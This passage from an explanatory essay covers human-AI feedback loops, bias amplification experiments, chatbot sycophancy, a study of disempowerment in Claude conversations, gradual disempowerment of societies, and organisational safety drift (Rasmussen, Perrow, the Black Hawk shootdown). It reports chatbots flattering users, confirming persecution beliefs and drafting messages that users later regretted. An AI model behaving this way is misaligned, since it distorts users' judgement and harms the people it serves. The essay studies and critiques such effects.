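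| Share corrected each round (r) | Bias at the start | After 12 rounds | After 24 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.03 | 1 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 0.06 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The bias shrinks once *r* exceeds *a*(*k* − 1), which is 0.06 here, so a modest amount of outside evidence can reverse the growth. A machine that copies the bias exactly (*k* = 1) never makes it grow, even if the person believes all of its output, and a machine with *k* below 1 reduces the bias.

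The model assumes that the machine learns from the person again in every round. If the machine stays the same, the person's bias can approach the machine's but not go past it.

### Experiments on bias amplification

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments on parts of this loop, with 1,401 participants in all. In the first experiment, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53 per cent of the time.

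The researchers trained an image-recognition program on these judgements, and it chose "more sad" for 65 per cent of new groups. A bias of 3 percentage points had become one of 15, so *k* was about 5. To find out why, they trained the program on other sets of labels:

| Labels used for training | Accuracy of the labels | Bias in the labels | Bias of the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 0 points | 1 point |
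| Correct answers with a few switched | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
| People's judgements | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random answers, slightly more often "sad" | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

When the labels are random, the faces don't help predict them. The best strategy is then to answer "more sad" every time, which matches 53 per cent of the labels. The program amplified the bias because the labels were noisy, and it hardly amplified the bias when they were accurate. A company that trains on people's opinions about a difficult question may therefore get a larger *k* than one that trains on measured results.

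New participants then worked with the biased program. In each trial they gave their own answer, saw the program's answer and could change theirs. When the program disagreed with them, they changed their answer about a third of the time. The main measure was their first answer, given before they saw the program's. They chose "more sad" 49.9 per cent of the time before working with the program and an average of 56.3 per cent while working with it. In the last block of trials the figure was 61.4 per cent, about three-quarters of the way towards the program's bias.

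Among the first 50 people, who worked alone, the bias instead shrank after the first block, which suggests that people can correct themselves to some extent. A comparison group who learned from other people's judgements did not amplify the bias, and neither did participants who then worked with that group's answers. When the researchers told participants that the program was a person, their bias grew less, so the label affected the bias as well as the answers did.

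These results cast doubt on the advice to record one's own judgement before seeing the machine's. The participants did this in every trial, and their first answers still became more biased. The recorded opinion may already reflect hundreds of the machine's earlier answers. Occasionally testing the person's judgement against known results would reveal drift that the record alone does not.

Glickman and Sharot call the process a feedback loop, but in this experiment nobody retrained the program on the final participants' answers. The experiment shows that a machine can amplify people's bias and that other people can then learn it, but not that the bias grows round after round, as it does in the model. People judging faces in half a second also have little chance to use outside evidence. The same mechanism can also improve people's judgements, as Glickman and Sharot found when participants worked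 with an accurate AI.

Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) argue in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* that research on human-machine systems may need to cover many rounds or longer periods. They describe a study by Shirado and colleagues in which pairs of people remotely drove robotic vehicles with varying help from automatic steering and braking. The researchers kept watching after they switched the help off, and found effects on how people gave way to each other that they would have missed if they had measured only immediate performance.

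### Chatbots that agree too readily

Conversation gives people more ways to pull a machine towards their own view. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. In a 2026 study in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues found sycophancy in leading chatbots and tested its effects. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, an article on AI and mental health, reports that flattering replies in the study could make people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict, and could make them trust, prefer and depend on the chatbot more.

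In the model's terms, flattery can raise the share *a* that people adopt and lower the correction *r* they receive. For example, someone who has quarrelled with a friend may not learn what the quarrel was about if a chatbot's support makes them less willing to call the friend.

A preference for flattery matters more if companies train chatbots on users' approval. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers commonly train a preference model to predict which replies people like, then use its scores to train the chatbot. People usually rate a reply soon after reading it, before they can know whether the advice worked. The paper found that even a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes gave higher scores to replies more likely to undermine the user's own judgement.

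### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues also looked for such effects in real use, analysing 1.5 million consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. A person who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is not disempowered in this sense, so the definition leaves out much ordinary deskilling.

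A single conversation rarely reveals someone's values, so the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One AI model discarded irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the potential in the rest from "none" to "severe". For example, a conversation had severe potential to distort beliefs if Claude confirmed a delusion or presented invented information. The stronger model also checked for signs of actual harm, such as a user's regret at sending a message Claude wrote.

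| What the study looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user's beliefs had actually become distorted | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Signs that a user was severely vulnerable | about 0.3% |

The other two kinds of severe potential were rarer than the first, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. At 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076 per cent would mean 76,000 conversations. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, the highest share for any topic, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

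When Claude distorted a user's beliefs, it usually did so by endorsing what the user already thought or by being too certain about things it could not know, such as another person's motives. It seldom invented anything. Users usually built on its replies, and most of the patterns escalated during the conversation. In one group of conversations, which ran to 50 to 100 exchanges or more, users repeatedly asked for the exact wording of romantic messages and sent it almost unchanged. Some people later regretted sending such messages and said things like "it wasn't me".

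The percentages are less certain than they look. More than 95 per cent of the AI's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, so a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". Severe ratings were also rare enough for small errors to matter. If the AI wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076 per cent. But the study probably missed many cases of actual harm, because people who come to regret something may never return to tell the chatbot. It covered one week and one company's product, and two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

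In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave conversations with such potential a thumbs-up more often than average. Both findings are consistent with training on approval making chatbots more flattering, but Sharma and colleagues do not claim to have shown that. The increase may instead have come from a change in who gave feedback, or from users trusting AI more.

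### Case reports of delusion

Doctors and journalists have described people who developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots, and some of these people came to harm. Such reports can show what happened to a particular person and suggest how a chatbot contributed, but they can't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many similar users had no trouble. It is also unclear from the reports whether the long conversations led to the delusions or the other way around, since someone who is becoming psychotic may talk to a chatbot all night because of the illness.

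The Claude study does not fill this gap. It found conversations in which Claude responded to stories of surveillance and persecution with words like "CONFIRMED", but it diagnosed nobody and did not follow users from one conversation to the next. Its category of severe distortion also includes cases where Claude gave invented information to people who had no delusions. To estimate the added risk, researchers would have to follow similar people whose chatbot use differs in amount or kind. The case reports are a good reason for chatbots not to confirm delusions, but they can't be used to estimate how many people chatbots have made ill.

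### Weakening the loop

Developers have most control over *k*. In the face experiment, accurate training labels almost eliminated the amplification. This remedy suits medical images that doctors can later check against a biopsy, but a question such as whether to leave a partner has no correct answer to use as a label. For personal advice, companies could ask users a week later whether they still approve of what they did. The companies would get fewer replies and get them later, but some would come from people who had changed their minds.

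Users can increase *r* by seeking evidence that does not come from the machine. A chatbot can encourage this, for example by pointing out that it has heard only one side of a quarrel. But the people who most need outside evidence may be the least likely to look for it, and some will switch to a more agreeable chatbot. A recommender can achieve part of the same effect by offering a more varied selection. This requires no effort from users, but they will see more suggestions they don't want.

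Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, argue more broadly that safety must come from designing systems in which the person and the AI regulate each other, not from constraining the AI from outside. They suggest, among other things, AI that justifies its claims, indicates uncertainty and uses diverse sources. These measures could help where the main danger is a gradual change in the user's judgement. Outside constraints are still necessary, because such measures would have done little about the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which were not conversing with a person.

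### Who steers

The 2023 online essay *Cyborgism* proposes a way for a person to work very closely with an AI while remaining in control. It was written for researchers who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, and it includes an appendix by one of them, who uses the name Janus. The essay recommends language models that have been trained only to predict text, and not yet to act as assistants. It argues that such a model has no preferences that steer the conversation, so "the human is the only one steering."

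Janus describes doing this with a program called Loom, which displays text as a branching tree. The model writes several continuations, Janus chooses one, and the model continues from there, usually for no more than a paragraph. Janus typically generates fewer than five continuations at a time, but sometimes as many as 100. Janus writes very little by hand.

A person who chooses one of four continuations written by a model supplies two bits, in Ashby's measure of variety. Over 50 paragraphs, the choices add up to roughly 100 bits, enough to pick out one path among about 10³⁰, so small choices can have a large cumulative effect. But two bits determine very little of what a paragraph contains. The model determines the rest, including which four options the person sees. This may not matter if the person cares only about the general direction, but they can't choose an idea that the model never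 offers.

Commenters on the essay raised a deeper objection. One wrote that nobody knows how to say whether a person retains control over a "cyborg" they have become part of. Another thought the failure would look less like a struggle between person and machine than like new goals that neither had before. A third supported the proposal but thought it false to say, without qualification, that the human steers, because the model also shapes the path between the human's choices. The essay acknowledges a significant risk of building systems in which the human is not the source of agency, partly because researchers have no precise definition of agency.

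The objection is strong because people judge the partnership with the same mind that the partnership may be changing. Glickman and Sharot found that participants were often unaware of how much the AI had influenced them. But researchers can still measure this influence by comparing a person's judgements before and after working with a machine, or by giving similar people the same question with and without its suggestion. Whether the influence amounts to a loss of control depends on which of the person's goals one takes as the standard.

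The proposal also applies to fewer people than its name suggests, because most people use assistants that companies have trained to behave in particular ways. According to the essay, such training makes a model more goal-directed and filters everything through the model's preferences and biases.

In *Cognition spaces*, Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) ask how well the person can regulate the human-machine pair, rather than who steers it. In a "regulated" pair, the person can still monitor, interpret and restrain their joint behaviour, and close coupling helps because corrections take effect quickly. In a "dysregulated" pair, which they call a "humanbot", the coupling is just as close, but the person's control has weakened, perhaps through isolation or over-attachment, so the feedback between them amplifies errors. This distinction fits the evidence on flattery. For now it only classifies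 cases, because Solé and colleagues give no scale for measuring how well a person regulates the pair.

### Whether the pair is one individual

Licklider's fig tree and its insect depend on each other completely, yet most people would call them two organisms. In 2020, David Krakauer and colleagues proposed treating something as an individual to the degree that it carries information from its past into its future, regardless of where its skin or bark ends. By this test, a person and a chatbot would be an individual to the degree that the two together carry information forward as a unit.

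The basic measure is mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If *S* is the state of the person and *M* the state of the machine, then

I(S; M) = Σ p(s, m) log₂ [p(s, m) / (p(s) p(m))]

Here *p*(*s*, *m*) is how often a particular pair of states occurs together, *p*(*s*) and *p*(*m*) are how often each occurs at all, and Σ means adding up over all the pairs. Suppose the person and the machine each answer "yes" to half of a long series of questions:

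| How often their answers match | Mutual information per question |
|---|---|
| Half the time, as by chance | 0 bits |
| Three-quarters of the time | 0.19 bits |
| Always | 1 bit |

Gutoreva and colleagues suggest using mutual information between a person's and an AI's decisions to measure how closely they are coupled. But decisions can match without either party influencing the other, as when two strangers answer the same easy sums. To show coupling, researchers would have to remove the effect of the shared questions, or change the machine's answers and see whether the person's change too.

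In *Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?*, Hu-Bolz and Stovold (2025) applied these ideas to a simulation of a user, a chatbot and the user's surroundings. The simulated user learned by trial and error which prompts worked. When the chatbot strongly influenced the user and changed slowly, mutual information between them stayed high, and the researchers interpreted the two as a cohesive unit.

That conclusion depends heavily on the measure. For the full simulation, Hu-Bolz and Stovold calculate how much information the next states of the user and the machine share, given their current states and surroundings. In the published equations, only the user's choice of prompt can then link the two next states, so the measure can't exceed the uncertainty in that choice. A user who always gives the same prompt in the same situation would score zero, however dependent they were on the machine. The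 researchers also chose the strength of every influence themselves and have not yet calibrated the model with real data, so it offers a possible way to calculate whether a pair is an individual without establishing that any real pair is one.

### Mutual benefit or parasitism

In biology, symbiosis includes relationships that harm one partner as well as those that benefit both. Hu-Bolz and Stovold describe how a chatbot might become a parasite on the person who uses it. Asking the chatbot takes less effort than finding something out directly, so the person's skill falls as their reliance grows, much as in Park and colleagues' model. Meanwhile, the chatbot collects information about the person and their surroundings.

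Transfer entropy has been used to detect parasitism. It measures how much one partner's past helps predict the other's future, beyond what the other's own past already reveals. In one simulation, the user strongly influenced the machine but learned almost nothing from it, and this relationship was described as parasitic.

However, information that flows mostly one way is not evidence of harm. A patient tells a doctor far more than the doctor tells the patient, yet the patient may still benefit more. The simulation also does not match the danger they describe, because they set the machine's influence on the user close to zero, whereas the person in their story has become almost unable to manage without the machine.

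In an evolutionary approach, the question is whose interests the relationship serves. The biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg have argued that people and AI could together become a new kind of evolutionary individual. According to *Cognition spaces*, which Hochberg co-wrote, such a transition would require formerly independent units to coordinate, suppress conflicts among themselves and pass on their traits together. Mitochondria, for example, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, descend from free-living bacteria. They now reproduce only inside the cell, so they generally do well when it does.

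A person and a chatbot don't meet these conditions today. Children do not inherit their parents' chatbot, and a company can copy a successful model to millions of people whether or not it was good for its earlier users. Solé and colleagues compare the current mutual adaptation to Lamarckian evolution, in which acquired changes pass on directly. They think Darwinian coevolution could follow if AI systems gained real agency and evolved by themselves. But they warn that without ways to align incentives, the result may be harmful dependence rather than a stable new individual.

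By this argument, whether the machine's success depends on the user doing well is a more useful test for parasitism than the direction of information. A company that charges for correct diagnoses loses money when its system fails the patient, but one that earns more the longer people talk can profit from a conversation that its user later regrets. Competition may then favour the more harmful product even if nobody intends harm.

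To measure whether a chatbot is good for its users, researchers need to compare them with people who have never used one. People who have relied on a chatbot for years will probably do worse when it is taken away, which will make the chatbot seem beneficial even if it caused their dependence. In the Turkish mathematics trial, only the comparison with students who had never had the chat program revealed the harm. Such comparisons will become harder as fewer people remain who have never used a chatbot.

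## How organisations and societies come to depend on machines

An organisation can lose control of its work even if nobody does anything colleagues would call a mistake. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen concluded this after decades of work on industrial accidents, and explained why in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997).

### Pressure towards the safety limit

Rasmussen pictured an organisation's way of working as a position in a space with three boundaries. They mark where the organisation goes bankrupt, where its staff have more work than they can bear, and where operation stops being safe. Between these boundaries people can do the job in many ways, and they keep trying small variations, which Rasmussen compared to the random movement of gas molecules.

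Managers favour whatever costs less, and staff favour whatever takes less effort. These preferences move an organisation's practice away from bankruptcy and overwork, but towards the limit of safe operation. This gradual movement, through decisions that each seem reasonable, is called drift.

Accountants can see bankruptcy coming and overworked staff complain, but the safety limit is much harder to see, partly because hazardous workplaces have several layers of protection. Suppose a software company has an automated checker, a human reviewer and a trial release to a few customers, and each independently misses one serious fault in ten. Together they miss one in 1,000. If each starts to miss three in ten, together they miss 27 in 1,000. The risk has risen 27-fold, but each team sees only a small change in its own work and knows that two other layers remain. Rasmussen expected such defences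 to decay when pressure to cut costs dominates, because a breach in one of them has no immediate visible effect.

In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep. Rasmussen's map of the accident also includes extra equipment that affected the ship's stability, overloaded lorries, excess passengers, the design of the berths, the company's standing orders and pressure to save time. The people who made these decisions worked in different places and couldn't see how their choices would combine. Captains had asked for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut, but managers had refused.

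Rasmussen argued that if someone had prevented the final slip in such a case, another would probably have caused the accident later. His model is a diagram without equations, so it can't predict when an accident will happen. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* turned it into a simulation that reproduces the drift. This shows that the idea is consistent, but not how often real organisations behave this way. Airlines have become far safer over several decades of fierce competition, so pressure to cut costs doesn't always make an industry less safe.

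### A company that shortens its reviews

Consider a company whose AI agents write software and whose staff review every change. Each December the managers note that there has been no serious accident and shorten the reviews. The figures are invented:

| Year | Minutes of review per change | Chance of a serious accident that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 1% |
| 2 | 20 | 2% |
| 3 | 12 | 4% |
| 4 | 6 | 8% |
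| 5 | 3 | 16% |

The chance of getting through the first four years without an accident is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.96 × 0.92, or about 86 per cent. Most companies that did this would therefore enter the fifth year having had no accidents, but with 16 times the original risk.

The managers are wrong to treat a year without accidents as strong evidence that the risk is low. Such a year is 99 per cent likely if the yearly risk is 1 per cent and 92 per cent likely if it is 8 per cent, so it hardly helps them tell the two risks apart. To be 95 per cent confident that the yearly risk was below 1 per cent, the company would need about 300 years without an accident under the same conditions. It can learn much faster from smaller events, such as faults that reach the trial release, but only if someone records them.

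### Normal accidents

The company in the example could have kept its 30-minute reviews. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that in some systems even careful people can't prevent every serious accident. He meant systems with two properties:

- **Interactive complexity:** parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators can't easily see.
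- **Tight coupling:** there is so little slack that a failure in one part quickly spreads to others.

A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department can wait. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled, so its operators may face a failure they have never imagined and have no time to work it out. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a valve stuck open while a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed, because the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. The operators, misled about how much water the reactor held, cut back its emergency cooling.

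Perrow thought no form of organisation could fully prevent accidents in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity requires people on the spot who are free to investigate and improvise, but tight coupling leaves no time for this and so requires central control and drilled responses. Extra safety devices also add parts that can interact. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the structure of the system, even if they are rare. He recommended abandoning nuclear power.

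Researchers at Berkeley, among them Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, replied with studies of organisations that ran hazardous systems with very few accidents. They found that American aircraft carriers used a strict hierarchy for routine work, but during busy flight operations authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem. Even junior sailors could stop a landing. In one often-told case, a sailor reported losing a tool on deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The ship sent its airborne aircraft to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the next day the sailor received a formal commendation. The carriers thus seemed to combine central and local control, which Perrow considered impossible, by switching between the two.

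The Berkeley researchers chose organisations with good records, so they can't show that these habits caused the records. An aircraft carrier can also send an approaching plane round again, which makes it less tightly coupled than it looks, and navies pay for spare people and constant training. Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using records of American nuclear weapons, and found alarming near misses in an organisation that seemed highly reliable from outside. But Perrow's theory is hard to refute, because there is no agreed measure of complexity or coupling, and its supporters can always say that a safe plant hasn't had its accident yet.

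Coupling is the more useful of Perrow's properties for a company with many AI agents. The company can't list all the ways the agents might affect one another, but it can delay their changes by an hour or keep a fault in one service from reaching the rest.

### The Black Hawk shootdown

On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The weather was clear, and an American radar aircraft was overhead to keep track of everyone. Scott Snook, an army officer and organisational researcher, looked for the breakdown that could explain this and didn't find one. His book *Friendly Fire* (2000) describes several gaps between the written rules and what people normally did:

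| Written rule | Usual practice | Effect that morning |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters sweep the no-fly zone before anyone else enters | Army helicopters often went in first | The fighter pilots expected no friendly aircraft |
| Aircraft in the zone use its radio frequency | Helicopters stayed on the frequency for outside it | The helicopter crews could not hear the fighters |
| Aircraft in the zone transmit its identification code | Helicopters kept the code for outside it | The fighters' electronic query for that code got no answer |

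The radar crew had been in contact with the helicopters but lost track of them as they flew low among mountains, and did not warn the F-15 pilots. The pilots flew past to look at the Black Hawks, mistook them for Iraqi helicopters and fired about eight minutes after their first radar contact.

Snook called this process practical drift, the slow separation of local practice from written procedure. The people who wrote the rules expected units to depend closely on one another. On most days the units had little contact, so each adjusted the rules to suit its own work, and the adjustments caused no trouble. The helicopters, for example, had used the wrong code for nearly three years. Each unit still assumed that the others were following the written rules, which mattered only on the rare day when one unit's safety depended on what another was doing.

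This differs slightly from Rasmussen's model, because practice can drift through convenience and lack of feedback even when nobody is trying to save money. The case is also a less pure example of drift than people sometimes suggest, because the pilots misidentified the helicopters, and everyone would have lived if they had identified them correctly. Drift explains why the helicopters' safety came to depend so heavily on a brief look from a fast jet.

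### Why spare capacity gets used up

According to the law of stretched systems, better technology seldom moves an organisation away from the safety limit for long. Organisations tend to run close to capacity, and when new technology makes the work easier, they use the gain to do more or go faster. David Woods and his colleagues took up the law from the organisational consultant Larry Hirschhorn.

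The software firm that He and colleagues studied used AI to write code faster, aiming to double its output. It could have kept output steady and spent the saved time on review and testing, but a competitor that used AI to increase output would then have shipped more features.

People can use up a safety margin in the same way. Rasmussen gives radar on ships and anti-lock brakes on cars as examples. In a study of Munich taxis in the 1980s, cabs with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as those without, apparently because their drivers drove more aggressively. Rasmussen adds that a wider margin can leave people worse off if it also makes loss of control more abrupt, because they will work just as close to the limit but have less chance of recovering.

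One exception to the law is the final reserve of fuel that airliners must carry and airlines may not plan to use. The reserve has remained even as engines have become cheaper or more efficient, because a regulator sets it for every airline and so no airline gains an advantage by giving it up.

### The moral crumple zone

When an organisation crosses the limit, it often blames the person who was nearest. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system may similarly absorb the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it, even though the operator had little control over what happened.

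After the Uber crash in Tempe, prosecutors decided in 2019 that the company was not criminally liable. They charged the car's operator with negligent homicide the next year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame, but Uber had left her alone as the last safeguard.

After an accident, an organisation can nearly always find someone to blame, because hardly anyone follows rules to the letter. Rasmussen points out that civil servants can strike just by following the rules. Even nuclear plant operators modify their instructions, often for sensible reasons. An investigator who compares what people did with what the manual required will therefore find a violation. Accident reviews commonly name human error as a decisive factor in 70 to 80 per cent of cases.

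Suppose the company with the three-minute reviews has an accident. The log shows which reviewer approved the faulty change, so the managers dismiss her and retrain the others. The next reviewer also gets three minutes. The managers believe they have removed the cause, and they will see nothing in the log to suggest otherwise until the next accident. A useful test is whether another competent person with the same time and information would have done better, because if not, replacing the reviewer won't help.

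Spreading responsibility widely can also make it unclear who is accountable. The American military court-martialled only one person for the Black Hawk shootdown, an officer on the radar aircraft, and the court acquitted him. Families of the 26 dead could reasonably ask who was answerable if everyone had only followed normal practice. The best answer is often senior managers, because they decide how much time and authority the operators get.

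### When societies need people less

Customers, courts and voters can push back against a company that drifts. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask what would happen if AI weakened these outside forces as well. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labour and thought. The second influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen it disappear.

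Employers need workers and pay them, and workers spend their wages on what they want. Consumer spending makes up nearly 70 per cent of the American economy, and about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour. If AI did most of the work, employers would need fewer workers, and people would have less money to spend and so less influence over what companies make.

States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and governments that want a skilled workforce have to educate it. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state that lives on taxes from AI companies to "rentier states", which live on oil or similar revenue and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Police officers can also refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and automating the police would remove that possibility.

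An idea that ruins the people who hold it has usually died out with them or their community. But AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves, and an idea could then thrive even if it harmed every person who adopted it.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that one of these systems would correct a failure in another. If people lost their wages, for instance, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But citizens would then depend on the state for their living, and the state would no longer need their taxes, which would make them more vulnerable to a bad government. This could happen even if each AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

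People might remain prosperous but have a shrinking say in what happens ("relative disempowerment"), or they might no longer be able to secure basic needs ("absolute disempowerment"). Sharma and colleagues, who measured disempowerment in single conversations with Claude, describe a possible link between those conversations and disempowerment across society. Teams of people and AI might produce work that reflects human values less well, yet replace purely human teams because they are faster or cheaper.

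This argument about incentives rests mainly on historical evidence. Rentier states support it, but Norway has become rich from oil and remains a stable democracy. Its democratic institutions are older than its oil industry, so a state's need for taxpayers is evidently not the only thing that keeps it responsive.

### Objections and replies

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that people will still own the machines. If AI systems earn no wages, the income from their work goes to the owners of capital. That could leave a small group with enormous power and most people with very little, but it would not disempower everyone. The essay's guess is that all people losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

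One reply is that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. In Britain, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs still collects taxes in the King's name, but the King has no say in how the government spends them. However, English kings lost their power through civil war and revolution, so they knew they were losing it. The objection succeeds against the claim that humanity as a whole must lose control. It doesn't help people who own no capital, and if control always belongs to particular people, their loss counts too.

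In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) objects that these scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. When people see their influence shrink, they form movements, demand new laws and sometimes reverse the trend. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but mostly to explain why it might fail. Jedlička is right that a forecast without conflict is incomplete, but strikes and tax revolts work because employers and governments need what people withhold. Opposition is therefore likely to be strongest early, while people's labour is still valuable. The two sides disagree mainly about whether people will act in time.

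*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues for optimism about gradual disempowerment, because a slow problem leaves time to study it and AI advisers could warn people what was coming. In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author answered that even perfectly loyal AI representatives might fail to solve problems that require everyone to cooperate. In an arms race, for example, each side's highly skilled diplomat might find better ways to commit to threats instead of a way to stop. He said he wasn't certain, and that it depends on whether cooperation gets easier or harder as everyone becomes more capable. A critic in the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* thought complete disempowerment unlikely but agreed that the conditions protecting people would be difficult to restore once lost.

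In a comment on Kulveit's forum post *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Matthew Barnett questioned whether it would be bad for people to lose influence to AI systems. He noted that industrialisation reduced the influence of the aristocracy, and few people regret it. But the aristocracy lost influence mainly to other people. Whether a similar transfer to AI systems could be good depends on what one thinks those systems are owed, which evidence about institutions cannot settle.

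### Whether organisations can still go back

People can depend on machines without being disempowered. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of getting it back. The same test is useful on a smaller scale, where results so far differ between sectors.

After the AI was removed in the Norwegian colonoscopy trial, detection rates were not significantly lower than before it was introduced. This was an easy case for removing AI because the doctors had all kept working and nobody had reorganised the clinics around it.

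Companies have also reversed some decisions to replace customer service staff with AI. The Swedish payments firm Klarna announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 people. In May 2025 its chief executive told Bloomberg that too much emphasis on cost had lowered quality, and the firm began recruiting people again, although the AI still handled most enquiries. That August the Commonwealth Bank of Australia withdrew 45 job cuts that it had justified with a new voice bot, after the staff union objected that call volumes were rising. Both companies could reverse their decisions because many people still knew how to do the work and customers complained quickly when the service was poor.

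Going back looks harder in software. For people to review every change at the April 2026 volume of the firm in He and colleagues' study, each reviewer would have to handle about 2.3 times as many changes as before the firm's AI target, and the typical change had grown longer. The firm could reduce its output instead, but it would still own a large amount of code that no person had read. It could probably still go back, but doing so would take more work with each month it waited.

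These cases involve single firms and a small trial. If a whole industry had to give up AI at once, its companies would compete for the same experienced people, and switching back to human workers would be much slower than Klarna's experience suggests.

### Fallback capacity, protected review time and outside audits

Fallback capacity is the people and equipment kept available to do essential work when the machine can't. It doesn't have to match the machine's output. Suppose an insurer's AI settles 900 of 1,000 claims a day and staff settle the other 100. If about a tenth of claims are urgent, the staff can settle those during a long breakdown and leave the rest, provided they can identify the urgent ones without the AI.

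Fallback capacity costs money every day and appears to do nothing, so by Rasmussen's reasoning it will be among the first things organisations cut. Regular drills with the machine switched off help, because a failed drill reveals the lost capacity before an accident does. Organisations can also share the cost of maintaining it. The US Naval Academy dropped most of its teaching of navigation by the stars in the late 1990s and restored it in 2015, partly out of fear of attacks on GPS. It could turn for help to the US Merchant Marine Academy, which had never stopped teaching the subject.

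Protected review time addresses the drift in the five-year example. Like the fuel reserve, it works only if managers can't trade it for output. A company's own promise is weak, because the managers who made it will face the same pressure next December. A legal minimum is stronger but crude, since 30 minutes may be too long for one change and too short for another. Reviewers can also spend the time badly. It is probably better to set the share of planted faults that reviewers must catch and let the company work out how much time they need.

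This would also follow Rasmussen's main recommendation, to make the boundary visible and let people practise near it. He thought safety campaigns could counter the pressure to cut costs only as long as someone kept them going.

An outside auditor doesn't share the organisation's habits and can notice what its staff have stopped seeing. Anyone who had compared the Black Hawks' identification codes with the written orders could have found the discrepancy in a day. Auditors have to watch the work itself to detect drift, since paperwork can describe a safe operation when the real one is not, as it did in northern Iraq.

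Auditors can drift as well. Rasmussen's study of shipping accidents describes how competition in the weak market of the 1980s undermined the control that insurers and national authorities had over shipping. Shipowners influenced the classification societies that certify ships, and the two groups did not keep legislators adequately informed. An AI company that chooses and pays its own auditor creates a similar incentive. Regulators could instead appoint the auditor and require it to publish its findings, though they would need experts whom AI companies also want to hire.

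All three remedies are weaker against the dependence of whole societies. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's role to be mostly stopgaps, because companies gain more from evading a limit when it requires them to give up more value, and a country that holds back alone may fall behind those that don't. They suggest tracking measures such as AI's share of economic output and of major corporate decisions. Voters could at least use these figures to debate where to set a limit while governments still need their votes, taxes and work.

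## Finding hazards before an accident

An auditor looking for drift needs to know which departures from the rules are dangerous. Engineers try to work this out in advance through hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm. In traditional methods, they look for parts that could break. In a failure modes and effects analysis, they list the components and ask how each could fail and what would follow. In a fault tree, they start from an accident and work backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. If the failures are independent, engineers can multiply their probabilities to estimate the risk.

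### Accidents without a broken part

Thrust reversers slow an airliner after landing, but opening them in flight is dangerous. Software therefore keeps them closed until it detects a landing, for example from the weight on the wheels and how fast they are spinning. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes an aircraft that landed on a very wet runway, where the wheels slid over the water. The software worked as its designers had specified but did not register a landing, so the pilots could not open the reversers and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway.

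A calculation that counts only component failures can greatly underestimate the risk here, as some invented numbers show. Suppose either of two sensors can unlock the reversers, and each fails once in 100,000 landings. If the failures are independent, both sensors fail together once in 10 billion landings. But if one landing in 10,000 is so wet that neither sensor registers it, the reversers stay locked a million times as often as the calculation predicts, even though both sensors are working. An engineer who thought of wet runways could add them to the fault tree, but someone looking for broken parts has little reason to think of them.

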